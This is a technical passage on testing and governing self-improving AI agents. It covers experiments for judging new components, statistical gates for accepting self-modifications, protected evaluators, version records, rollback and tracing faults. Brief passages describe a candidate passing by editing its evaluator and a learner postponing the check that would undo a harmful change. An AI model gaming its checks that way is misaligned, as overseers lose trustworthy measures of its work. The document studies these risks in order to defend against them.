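The theory gives a reason to limit growth, but a team can't tell from it whether a particular archive, memory or editable level is worth having. The team has to find that out by experiment, and it can combine the methods in these studies into a practical test. Suppose engineers want to add a memory of failed edits to a simple loop that improves a training script.

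1. **Write down what the component should change.** The memory should reduce the number of times the agent repeats a failed edit, and this should lower the final error for the same money. If repeats fall and the error does not, the component works but is not useful.

2. **Replay old runs where possible.** For a component that chooses between recorded options, such as a rule for selecting parents, run it on past logs and count how often it would have chosen differently. This cheap check exposed the idle penalty in AIDE². It cannot settle the value of a memory, which would have led the agent to write different edits in the first place.

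3. **Choose simple opponents.** Include the loop without the memory, independent random sampling, and a version that sees a few earlier attempts chosen at random. If the system designs agents, include a majority vote. If the proposal is to open level 2, include a fixed improver that somebody has written carefully for the task, because beating a one-line instruction proves little.

4. **Make the conditions equal.** Every version should have the same language model, task description, starting script, permitted changes and evaluator. Give each the same total budget, and count the tokens that the memory adds to every prompt. Advice from experts belongs in all the prompts or in none.

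5. **Repeat the whole search.** Running one final script ten times measures the noise in that script, but not the luck of the search that found it. Run the complete search several times with and without the memory. If possible, also move the memory alone into a fresh system, as Zhang and colleagues did with the meta agent, to see whether the benefit goes with it.

6. **Measure the winners again on new tasks.** Gideoni and colleagues suggest screening all candidates cheaply and then measuring the top fifth more thoroughly, which they estimate costs half as much as measuring everything thoroughly. For final results on question sets like theirs, they recommend at least 300 questions, counting repeats, and 95% intervals. They also recommend reporting the probability that a single run of one version beats a single run of the other, since one exceptional result can distort an average.

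7. **Count the upkeep, and remove the component if the result is a tie.** Someone will have to read the memory during investigations, restore it along with the code and test it after every change to the loop. A gain too small to detect over several searches is unlikely to repay that work.

If a component passes, the team should test it again whenever the language model changes. Srikanth and colleagues ran their first and last research agents with three models. On ALE-Bench, the evolved harness helped all three, and with Gemini 3 Flash it beat the original harness running on Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Fable 5. On the machine learning competitions, Fable 5 scored about the same with either harness, so a team using it for such work could return to the original harness with little or no loss in performance.

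## Deciding whether to accept a change

A team that adds a memory to its loop can repeat the whole search several times before deciding whether to keep the memory. The loop itself accepts or rejects changes all the time without supervision, often based on one small test. Any useless changes that its acceptance rule lets through stay in the system, and somebody has to maintain them.

The strictest acceptance rule requires a mathematical proof that the change is worth making. Less strict rules require enough statistical evidence to keep the chance of a mistake below a set limit, either over the whole run or for each change separately. Even looser rules require only a minimum gain in score, or any gain. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive does not require a gain.

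### Proof before change

Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It is a program that does its ordinary work while part of it searches for proofs about its own code. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after it has proved that

expected utility if it makes the rewrite now > expected utility if it continues with its present code.

The right-hand side includes everything the machine might do if it waits, such as finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that the new code does better on the current task is not enough. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) explains that the theory also counts time spent searching for proofs, and assumes that the machine has only one lifetime and cannot repeat a trial.

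Such proofs can concern expected values, so randomness alone does not rule them out. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the difficulty is getting a good enough model of a complex learning system and then proving something about it. To prove that a lower learning rate will help a neural network, the machine would need premises about the data the network will encounter and a theorem about where gradient descent ends up from random starting weights. Researchers can train the network at both rates and compare the results, but this gives only a noisy sample.

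### Keeping whatever scores higher

Most systems test the candidate and keep it if it scores higher than the current version. Suppose the candidate is no better, and each version has an even chance of solving any task. The candidate will still score higher in about 46% of comparisons on 40 tasks. A system that tried 30 such candidates, retesting the current version each time, would keep about 14 of them.

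*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this effect in small language models that revised their own prompts for school mathematics. The loop judged every edit on the same 40 problems, and the study tested the accepted edits on a separate set of 120. When no large improvement was available, the loop still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement on the separate set. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points.

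Hiding the test tasks from the agent that proposes changes does not remove this noise. Each decision also carries some information about the hidden tasks into the next version, so after hundreds of decisions the system is partly fitted to those tasks.

Testing a change on somewhat more tasks may not make the decision much more reliable. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a nine-billion-parameter model rewrite its own system prompt, and recorded how eight candidate prompts per round performed on 3,000 tasks. A candidate qualified if it gained at least two points in mathematics and lost no more than two on general knowledge. They then used these records to replay a common type of gate, which accepts the first candidate that beats the current prompt on a small fresh batch of tasks without scoring lower on a second batch of general questions. The gate accepted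 a candidate that did not qualify in 57.8% of replays with batches of three tasks, 78.6% with ten and 77.1% with thirty. Larger batches probably did worse because they produce fewer ties, which the gate rejects. When the three-task gate decided which changes to keep in runs from three starting points, it accepted 22 changes, 18 of which did not qualify, and accuracy in mathematics ended slightly lower than it began.

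Requiring a minimum gain before accepting a change helps if the minimum is larger than the noise in the scores. In *CogRSI* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rules for working out what the characters in a story know. The score of an unchanged set of rules varied by 2.7 points from one group of 80 questions to another. With four candidates competing in each round, a one-point minimum let through a candidate with no real gain in 70% of rounds. A three-point minimum, combined with a check that the gain appeared in at least two of three groups, raised the share of accepted changes that helped on new questions from 63.6% to 83.3%. The 83.3% is only five changes out of six, in the simplest version of the loop.

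ZayxShawn replaced the margin with a betting test. The test runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1 and, on each remaining task, bets half the current stake that the candidate succeeded, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed sequence.

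If the candidate is no better, these bets are at best fair, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however often the loop checks the stake, so the loop can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In each of five runs with one large improvement hidden among useless edits, the test accepted only the improvement. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. When the hidden improvement was worth only 18 points, the average gain was 14 points, because weaker evidence takes longer to accumulate.

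The limit of 1 in 20 applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tried 200 useless candidates could accept up to ten of them on average. The theorem also does not cover reusing the same 40 problems to guide successive proposals.

### An error allowance for the whole run

A Statistical Gödel Machine limits the probability that it ever accepts a change that does not improve it. The team chooses this limit, δ, which might be 5%. Each attempt to change the system then follows five steps.

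1. The system proposes changes and may screen them on development tasks. These results do not count as evidence for acceptance.
2. It chooses one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the scoring rule, the method of sampling tasks and the statistical test.
3. It reserves an error allowance before it sees any new results. Attempt number k receives αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5%, this gives 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth.
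4. It runs both versions on the same freshly sampled tasks and applies the test, which must have a probability of at most αₖ of accepting a candidate that is no better.
5. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the incumbent stays. In both cases the allowance is spent, and the next proposals start from the version now in use.

Failed and interrupted attempts count too. If a restart set k back to 1, the system could claim the largest allowance again and again.

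The proof adds up the risks. Let Bₖ be the event that attempt k accepts a change that brings no improvement. Earlier results may have influenced the choice of candidate, but the candidate is frozen before the new test, so the probability of Bₖ is still at most αₖ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which mathematicians call the union bound. Therefore

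P(B₁ or B₂ or B₃ or …) ≤ Σ δ/[k(k + 1)] = δ Σ [1/k − 1/(k + 1)] = δ.

In the last sum, every term after the initial 1 cancels with its neighbour. The attempts need not be independent, and the team need not know in advance how many there will be. If the system always uses the same measure of utility, with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted change raises utility. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will accept any change, since a rule that rejects every change also satisfies it.

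Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a small problem where they could calculate the true effect of every change. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals. Each proposed change altered the number of intervals. The score was the share of curves on which the error stayed within a tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds at each of two tolerances. The "screening alone" procedure accepted any candidate that did better on eight sampled tasks. The "separate tests" procedure added a confirmation test with a 5% limit for each candidate but no limit for the run.

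| Tolerance | Acceptance rule | Runs with a non-improving change | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Separate tests | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Refuse everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening alone | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Separate tests | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
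| 0.0001 | Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Refuse everything | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, confirmation prevented harmful changes, but it raised the final score by less than two points and required almost nine times as many tests. Screening made no mistakes at the stricter tolerance, so confirmation was unnecessary there. Separate tests did as well as the shared allowance at both tolerances and required less testing, so this simulation gives no reason to prefer the shared allowance.

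A second, more artificial simulation did show a difference. Separate tests let through at least one change that brought no improvement in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the shared allowance. Nearly all the mistakes the shared allowance prevented were changes with no effect. It also rejected more useful changes, and when even the larger gains were modest, the number of useful changes accepted fell from about 1.3 per run to 0.3. The shared allowance would therefore have done little to protect performance, but a team that has to read and maintain every accepted edit has more reason to use it.

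### What the evidence costs

One simple test accepts a candidate if its average gain over n paired tasks exceeds √(2 ln(1/αₖ)/n). For a true gain of μ, the test succeeds with probability at least 1 − β if

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

For a true gain of 0.02 (two percentage points), with δ = 0.05 and an 80% chance of detection (β = 0.2), the formula gives about 51,000 paired observations on the first attempt. In that case αₖ is 0.025, the factor 2/μ² is 5,000, and the squared bracket is (1.92 + 1.27)², or about 10.2. On the tenth attempt αₖ is about 0.00045, and the number rises to about 82,000. With the 200 tasks that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses for its best children, the formula guarantees an 80% chance of detection on the first attempt only for gains of about 32 points or more.

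These numbers are enough for this test, but other tests can require far fewer observations. The formula assumes the worst possible noise, whereas two versions of an agent usually agree on most tasks. If they disagree on only 10% of tasks, the standard approximation for a paired test gives about 2,000 observations for the first attempt and 4,300 for the tenth. Both figures are still several times the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the benchmark.

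The time needed to confirm a change depends greatly on the system being tested. Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and let a simple loop propose lower learning rates for further training. The first selected candidate gained 11.9 points over 25,000 paired images, and the system accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but in the confirmation test it was right on 401 images that the incumbent got wrong and wrong on 405 that the incumbent got right, so the system rejected it. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computation, while each round of training took more than an hour. A coding agent may need many minutes for a single task, so confirmation can easily become the most time-consuming step.

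The chance of accepting a real improvement falls as the allowances shrink, unless the tests get larger. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system with a fixed cap on the evidence per attempt will accept only finitely many changes. Giving the system a new allowance removes this limit, but the original guarantee for its whole lifetime no longer holds.

### Certifying a model or a training procedure

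In the image experiment, the test certified one trained model. It did not show that the lower learning rate would produce a better model if somebody repeated the training with different random numbers. Certifying a training procedure requires two new training runs for each paired observation, one under each procedure, whereas certifying a frozen model requires comparing two models on a new example.

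The autoresearch loop keeps or discards each edited script based on the performance of a single model trained with it. That model may perform well because of a lucky random start rather than the edit, so the loop can permanently keep a useless edit.

The worst-case formula requires about 51,000 pairs of runs to certify a two-point gain from an edited script, which would take nearly a year on one graphics processor at five minutes a run. A test suited to the actual variation between runs could need far fewer, but a handful is rarely enough. Wu and colleagues found an average gain of 2.2 points over 30 paired runs in earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, but their lower bounds for the true gain were still negative. A team that cannot do enough runs to certify its training script can instead certify each model before release and treat the script as unproven.

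### Later gates

The system in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* reduces the evaluation needed by deciding only which candidates meet the requirement on a fixed set of 3,000 tasks. Its verdicts don't cover tasks outside the set. It uses one set of results for the incumbent across all candidates. The system reads results in random order, uses earlier rounds to predict the unread ones, and stops once the verdict is clear. On the recorded rounds, it read 19.4% of the results on average and never gave a wrong verdict.

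With the same budget, a loop with this gate completed 12 rounds, while a loop that tested every candidate on every task completed four. Average accuracy in mathematics over three starting points rose by 11.2 points with the gate and by 5.3 with full testing. In 41 of the 48 recorded rounds, the correct decision was to reject every candidate. Screening candidates on a small batch before a full test can also reject changes that should be accepted. One pipeline that did this accepted nothing in 40 of the 56 replays where a qualifying candidate was available, because all the qualifying candidates had failed on the first small batch.

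The guarantee covers only the fixed tasks, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues also compared the first and last prompts on new tasks. Accuracy in mathematics rose by an average of 4.9 points across the six recorded sequences, though one sequence gained 13.8 points.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, first released as *Safe Harness Self-Evolution*, ask how much a repair must gain to outweigh damage elsewhere. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate, L the gain that the candidate's work on failed tasks adds to the overall score, and δ the largest average change allowed on tasks the incumbent already handles (a different δ from the error limit above). Then

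overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

If an agent fails 40% of the time and the rule allows a two-point change on the other 60% of cases, the overall score could fall by 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 points. Repairs must therefore add more than 1.2 points to that score, plus an allowance for measurement error. Cai and colleagues call their test "Two-Gate", but it is unrelated to the capacity rule described earlier.

Their rule accepts no changes to an agent that scores above a certain ceiling, because it counts the whole permitted change as a possible loss. With a 5% failure rate, a permitted change of two points and a combined measurement error of three points, the rule rejects every further change to an agent that already scores 95.1%. Better measurement raises the ceiling. They also propose a second rule that raises it by estimating how much each candidate has actually lost on tasks the incumbent handles.

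*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, a system that builds on Statistical Gödel Machines. An edit to an agent can change the results used to judge later edits. SEA's gate therefore subtracts a penalty for this shift from its cautious estimate of the gain, and accepts the edit if any remaining loss is below a small tolerance. The individual methods come from published theorems, but Sengupta leaves open whether the combination is safe. Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding runs because it took too long, so SEA's results on SWE-bench do not show how well the gate works.

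### Slow decline through "not worse" approvals

A rule that tolerates a small loss can allow a large one if the system applies it repeatedly. Suppose each new version may be up to one point worse than the one before, and the system approves ten versions in a row that each lose 0.8 points. Every approval follows the rule, but the tenth version is eight points worse than the original.

Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied this decline, which they call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (2021). According to Wu and colleagues, the paper considers medical prediction models that change automatically after approval, and tests policies that use newly collected data to limit bad approvals. One policy limits the chance of ever making a bad approval. Feng and colleagues also found that a policy can use up its error allowance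 and then approve fewer good changes.

Several of the newer gates carry the same risk of slow decline. SEA tolerates some loss, and *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* allows general knowledge to fall by two points with every accepted change. General knowledge rose by 0.4 points on average in the six recorded sequences, but the rule would have allowed a decline. Undoing the latest change would recover only the loss from that change. A team can guard against slow decline by also comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier version and limiting the total loss since that version.

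### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Like the capacity rule, all these tests must be protected from the system they govern, because a candidate that can edit the evaluator can pass by making the tasks easier. Wu and colleagues therefore put the scoring code, the access to confirmation data, the statistical test and the record of used allowances in a protected layer that no candidate can change. Replacing the evaluator needs a separate argument, because a certificate from the old evaluator does not justify the replacement.

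*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that edits its own harness. All its safeguards, including the sandboxes and the check on which files an edit touches, are outside the part the agent can edit. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) makes an exception for a local evaluator, allowing edits only when its scores disagree with the real-world evaluator's results. Unauthorized changes to evaluators are a matter for auditing.

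A fixed evaluator also has a drawback. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Alex Iacob argues that a test limits further improvement once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. Some work, such as writing scientific papers, has no objective test. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore let evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge.

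One system divides the search into periods. During each period, a single frozen evaluator judges every agent. Meanwhile, candidate replacements for the evaluator compete on a separate set of examples with trusted answers, such as proofs that people have graded. At the end of the period, a candidate takes over only if it does better on those examples than the current evaluator. If the evaluator is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and keeps the rest. The agents do not control the trusted examples or the code that runs the search.

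When the reviewer evolved along with the paper-writing agents, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the agents' papers, compared with 21.8% when the reviewer was fixed and the amount of search was the same. One of the four panel reviewers came from the new system, and no human reviewer saw the papers. In coding, where tests already existed, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of unseen tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%.

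Changing the evaluator can also correct a fault in it. The reviewer evolved by the older method accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. When the search rewarded new reviewers for rejecting papers that their predecessor had wrongly favoured, it found one that accepted both kinds at similar rates but was less accurate overall, at about 80%.

A maintainer loses the continuous record of progress when the reviewer changes. Scores from different periods are comparable only if they are based on the same trusted examples. The agents that write papers have no such examples, so the system can identify the best writer under each reviewer but not the best of the whole run. A drop in score after a change of reviewer does not mean that the agents have got worse. To compare writers across periods, Iacob and colleagues had to judge them again with a fixed panel. The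 University of Cambridge describes the work as preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far it can go.

### A version's score and its descendants

Even a perfectly measured score reflects only the current version of a self-improving agent, and a mediocre coder may be a good starting point for further edits. Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied the search trees of two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the coding agent by Robeyns and colleagues. They compared the scores that guided each search with the best performance later reached by each version's descendants. Weighted by the number of tests, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 none.

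Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which version to modify by pooling the test results of each version and all its descendants. If a version passed 4 of 10 tests and its descendants passed 36 of 50, its estimate is 40/60, or 67%, rather than 40%. After they excluded results that would have revealed the descendants' best performance, the estimate correlated with that performance at 0.78 and 0.63 on two benchmarks. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the final agent solved 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for Robeyns and colleagues' system. It solved only two more tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the new method also used less than half as much processor time.

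These results are a reason to use different acceptance rules for different purposes. A system can use a loose rule to choose which versions to keep in the archive as possible parents, and a strict rule to choose which version replaces the one in service. The search can then still build on weak versions, while the people who run the service maintain only the versions that passed the strict test.

### Checking the content of a change

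A change can raise the score for a reason that has little to do with the explanation written in it. In CogRSI, one accepted rule was to assume that a character knows about an event if the character was in the room. The rule gives the wrong answer if the character was asleep. No training story included a sleeping character, so no score in the loop could have exposed the error.

Zheng and colleagues looked for such errors directly. Two language models independently translated each rule into code, and a program ran the code on about 85,000 questions about 6,000 small story worlds. The answer to each question follows from who saw or heard what. They called a rule invalid if both translations gave the same wrong answer to at least one question that the rule claimed to cover. Of 573 proposed rules, 286 were invalid and 44 were valid. The audit could not decide the other 243, because the translations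 disagreed too much on 84 and the remaining 159 almost never applied. Of the 330 rules it could decide, 86.7% were invalid.

The scores barely distinguished valid rules from invalid ones. In the loop's own trials, valid rules lowered accuracy by an average of 1.22 points and invalid rules by 1.47. Of the 28 decided rules that met the three-point margin, only three were valid. Adding a gate that tested pairs of stories differing in one fact did not improve that proportion.

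Even so, the learned rules helped. On 800 new pairs of stories, the model scored 96.6% with a set of them and 94.5% with a correct principle written by experts. The model seems to have treated the rules as hints that the story could override, since removing the conditions on when each rule applied made almost no difference. But a maintainer who reads such a rule as a description of the system's behaviour will be misled, and another model might follow it literally.

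This kind of audit needs a formal model of the subject. Zheng and colleagues could build one because their stories involve a few people and objects in one room. Nobody has an equivalent model for everything a coding agent does. Even so, many accepted edits contain claims that a team can check one at a time. For example, if an agent adds a note that a tool never overwrites existing files, a reviewer can run the tool in a folder where its output file already exists.

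## Recording changes and tracing a fault to its cause

Even a strict acceptance rule lets some faults through, because a test cannot catch a fault that none of its tasks trigger. Suppose a coding agent has accepted 80 changes to itself over three months, and a user reports that it sometimes deletes the last line of a file. The maintainer has to find the change that caused this. Because the agent edits its own code, the maintainer must also check whether the fault has damaged later versions of the agent. Both jobs depend on records the system made when each change happened.

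### What to record

The maintainer will need to rebuild earlier versions of the agent and run them again. That takes the following records for every version:

- its code, prompts and settings, including any memory file it reads
- the weights of every model the system trains, and the exact version of any outside model it calls
- the data it learned from, as fixed copies
- the random seeds
- its parent, the change that separates the two, and the reason given for the change
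- its test results for each task, with the version of the evaluator
- the version of the improvement mechanism that made the change

Ordinary version control records the author of each change by name. In a self-modifying system, the author is a program that also changes, so the name is not enough. If version 30 of the system acquired a broken editing tool, every change made with that tool is suspect, and the last item on the list identifies those changes.

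Settings deserve as much care as code. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues observed from their experience at Google that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code. They give examples of the details that accumulate in configuration, such as an input that the system logged wrongly for four days, or one that does not exist before a certain date. Restoring the code without these details produces a different system.

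Storing the seeds and retraining is a poor substitute for storing the weights, because tiny numerical differences can grow during training. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) trained a small network 100 times for 40 steps. They fixed all the randomness and varied only the learning rate, between 0.1469 and 0.1484. The runs started out alike but ended with drastically different networks. Rounding differences between two processors are much smaller than these differences in learning rate, but they can become large over a long training run, which has far more than 40 steps.

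### Replaying and branching a run

An event log is an ordered list of what a system has done. The system can add entries but cannot change existing ones. Most agents keep their working state in prompts, files and databases, and write a log only as a by-product. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program that treats the log as the authoritative record and computes the agent's current state from it.

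Each entry in the log has a number, a type, its contents, a time, the name of the component that produced it and, if another entry caused it, a pointer to that entry. Components called behaviours respond to new entries by adding more. Nakajima's example is a system that researches companies for investors. When a new company is added, one behaviour writes questions about it, and another searches documents in response to each question. A reader can follow the pointers back from a claim in the final memo to the model call that produced it.

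A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so rerunning an agent does not normally reproduce what it did. ActiveGraph saves every answer under a fingerprint of the whole request, which covers the prompt, the model's name and the available tools. When a replay reaches a request with the same fingerprint, it uses the saved answer instead of calling the model. In strict mode, the replay also compares each new log entry with the original and stops at the first difference. This exposes components that depend on something outside the log, such as the computer's clock.

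A user can also branch a run, which copies the log up to a chosen entry and continues separately from there. If somebody changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, the branch reuses saved answers for the first 149 steps, and only the remaining steps cost money. ActiveGraph can then list the differences between the two results.

The agent's rules are part of the log, so changes to them are recorded like any other entry. Nakajima proposes that a self-improving agent could branch at every suggested change, run the branch and compare it with the original, but the paper does not test this on such an agent. The paper's demonstration covered three companies and produced 671 entries and 103 model calls, and a second run gave an identical log. All the answers came from files prepared in advance, so the demonstration confirms that the record-keeping works but provides no evidence that it improves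 an agent.

A branch also gives limited evidence, because the model must generate new answers to any requests the change affects, and those answers vary by chance. One branch that beats the original run is a single noisy comparison, like those that led to wrong decisions under the simple acceptance rules. If the provider withdraws the model, the team can still replay its old runs but cannot continue them from a branch with the same model.

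### Undoing changes that did not speed up reward

Good records let a system return to an earlier version, but it still needs a rule for when to do so. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gives one that a learner can apply throughout its life. This rule, the success-story algorithm, undoes any change that has not been followed by faster reward.

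The learner has a policy, a set of probabilities that determine what it does next. It keeps a stack, a pile of records in which the newest is on top. Before each change to the policy, it puts the old values on the stack. From time to time it carries out a check:

1. It finds the newest mark on the stack. A mark records a time and the total reward up to then. If there is no mark, it adds one and the check ends.
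2. It calculates the reward per unit of time since the newest mark, and the same rate since the mark below it, or since the learner's start if there is none below.
3. If the rate since the newest mark is higher, it keeps the changes, adds a mark for the present moment and ends the check.
4. Otherwise it restores all the values saved since the newest mark, removes that mark and returns to the first step.

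Suppose a learner made one group of changes just after hour 100, when its total reward was 50, and another just after hour 200, when the total was 120. At hour 300 the total is 170. The learner has earned 0.5 per hour since the second group of changes and 0.6 since the first, so it undoes the second group. It then compares 0.6 with the rate over its whole life, 170/300 or about 0.57, and keeps the first group because 0.6 is higher.

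If R(t) is the total reward at time t, and the surviving marks date from t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ, every check leaves the learner with

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(t₁)]/(t − t₁) < … < [R(t) − R(tₙ)]/(t − tₙ).

Reward has therefore come faster since each surviving group of changes than since the surviving group before it. The measurement includes time spent on learning and checking, which lowers the reward rate. A change also gets credit for reward that came after later changes, which is useful if the earlier change made them possible.

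Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm in a maze with seven goals, adding more distant goals as the learner progressed. The learner searched for short programs that reached each goal and raised the probability of instructions that had worked. When it carried this knowledge from one set of goals to the next, it needed about 1.82 million steps in total without the algorithm and 0.87 million with it. At the end, 996 policy changes were still in force without the algorithm and 63 with it. In one case, the learner had adapted too closely to the simplest program that reached the fifth goal. After a long period with little reward, the algorithm undid some of those changes, and the learner then found the sixth goal sooner.

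The evidence for each change is still very thin. The learner runs only once, so the algorithm has a single observation for each group of changes, which is the reward received since they were made. If the tasks happen to become easier after a harmful change, the algorithm keeps it, and it may undo a useful change if the tasks become harder. The stack also forces the learner to undo changes in reverse order, so it cannot remove an old change and keep the newer ones.

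In another experiment, the learner's instructions could rewrite the policy that generated them. The learner made about 500,000 changes, of which about 200 survived. It could also postpone the next check. *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) presents this as an advantage, because the learner can wait until its reward statistics are reliable. But a harmful change can also make the learner postpone the check that would remove it, so a maintainer would do better to set the timing of the checks from outside the learner.

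### What a rollback cannot restore

The success-story algorithm restores only the policy. The learner's environment and working memory stay as the bad changes left them. Similarly, restoring a coding agent's code does not undo any messages it sent, files it deleted or money it spent. ActiveGraph can replay the record of an external action without performing the action again, but it cannot undo the original action.

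A fault can return after a rollback through the data used for retraining. Sculley and colleagues point out that a model often influences which data it will later learn from. If a spam filter wrongly blocks invoices, few users see those invoices and report the mistake, so a team that restores last month's filter and retrains it on this month's reports may get the same fault again. Other systems, which Sculley and colleagues call undeclared consumers, may also have copied the filter's decisions without the filter's owners knowing.

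Some records should survive a rollback, including the count of statistical tests already run and the description of the faulty change. Without that description, the system may propose the same change again.

### Why the cause is hard to find

A fault may have no visible effect until long after it was introduced. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. A self-improving system can accumulate such code quickly if it keeps changes that have no measurable effect.

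The parts of a machine learning system also depend on each other in ways that the code does not show. Sculley and colleagues summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the meaning of one input shifts, training may change the weight of every other input. They count this entanglement as a form of *technical debt*, the future maintenance work that a team creates by building something quickly. Correcting a mistake can even make the whole system worse. Suppose an input has always been 10% too high and the model has learned to allow for that. When somebody fixes the input, the model's predictions become wrong, and the search for the fault leads to the fix, even though the fix was correct.

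Layers of corrections make this worse. A team may train a second model to correct the first, and a third to correct the second. Improving the first model can lower the accuracy of the whole chain. Sculley and colleagues warn that the team may be unable to improve any part without damaging the rest. An agent that edits itself in response to its latest failures can easily build such a chain, because compensating for an earlier fault often takes less work than finding it.

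Finally, an agent that edits its own code may use the faulty part to make the repair. If its editing tool drops the last line of whatever it writes, the agent's fix to that tool may lose its last line too. Ordinary software avoids this problem because the programmer fixes it with an editor that the fault has not touched. A maintainer can avoid it by having a version of the agent from before the fault make the repair, or by fixing the code by hand.

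### A fault that crosses three levels

A small calculation shows how a fault at one level can appear at another. A program has to minimise x²/2, starting from x = 1. The gradient of this function is x, so gradient descent with step size α changes x to

x − αx = (1 − α)x.

Any fixed step size between 0 and 2 brings x closer to zero. Above 2, x changes sign and grows at every step.

Here x is level 0 and gradient descent with its current step size is level 1. At level 2, another rule adjusts the step size, which begins at 0.1. After each step, it adds β times the product of the last two gradients:

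new α = old α + β × (latest gradient) × (previous gradient).

If both gradients have the same sign, x has not yet reached the minimum, and the rule lengthens the next step. If the signs differ, x has overshot and the rule shortens it. This is a simple form of hypergradient descent, a method about 25 years old with a reputation for instability. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Chu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains the instability mathematically and proposes ways to deal with it.

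The first step moves x from 1 to 0.9, so the product of the gradients is 0.9. With β = 0.1, the next step size is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, and x moves to about 0.73. With β = 3, the next step size is 0.1 + 2.7 = 2.8, and x jumps to −1.62. The rule then overcorrects for the overshoot and sets the step size to about −1.57. A negative step size makes gradient descent move uphill, so x goes to −4.17. The next step takes it to about 74.

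The maintainer first notices that x is moving away from zero, which is a symptom at level 0. Setting x back to 1 does not help, because the step size of 2.8 sends it to −1.8. The maintainer may then find the strange step size and reset it to 0.1 when x is at −1.62. This appears to work for one step, as x moves to −1.46. But the gradients are now larger than at the start, so the rule sets the next step size to 7.19 and x jumps to 9.02.

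The lasting repair is at level 2. If the maintainer instead sets β to 0.1 when x is at −1.62, and leaves the rule to correct the step size of 2.8, x moves as far as −3.27 but is within 0.03 of zero after four steps. Because the system looks worse for two steps after this repair, and the wrong repair makes it look better for one step, a maintainer who judges repairs by their immediate effect would choose the wrong one.

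### Three ways to search for the cause

If the starting version of the coding agent worked and version 80 has the fault, the maintainer can test version 40. If that version works, the fault arrived later, and otherwise it had arrived by then. Each test in this method, called bisection, halves the number of changes that could have caused the fault, so seven tests are enough for 80 changes. In an archive with many branches, the maintainer searches only the faulty version's ancestors.

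Bisection is reliable only if the fault persists once introduced and shows up in every test. If a fault appears in 30% of runs, a single run of a faulty version will miss it 70% of the time, and one miss sends the rest of the search in the wrong direction. Running each version ten times reduces the chance of missing the fault to about 3% per faulty version, but testing seven versions may then take 70 runs, and the risk of a wrong turn could still approach 20%. If the fault disappears and comes back, bisection finds one of the points where it appeared, which may not be the first.

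Bisection finds the change at which a symptom begins, but the fault may have entered earlier. Suppose version 30 acquired the editing tool that drops last lines, but the agent's own code first lost an important line in version 34. Bisecting the resulting crash leads to change 34, whose description may be sensible. The record of the improvement mechanism shows that version 33 made this change with the broken tool. To confirm the cause, the maintainer can have versions 29 and 33 each make the same edit several times, starting from identical copies of the code. If only version 33 loses lines, the fault is in the mechanism.

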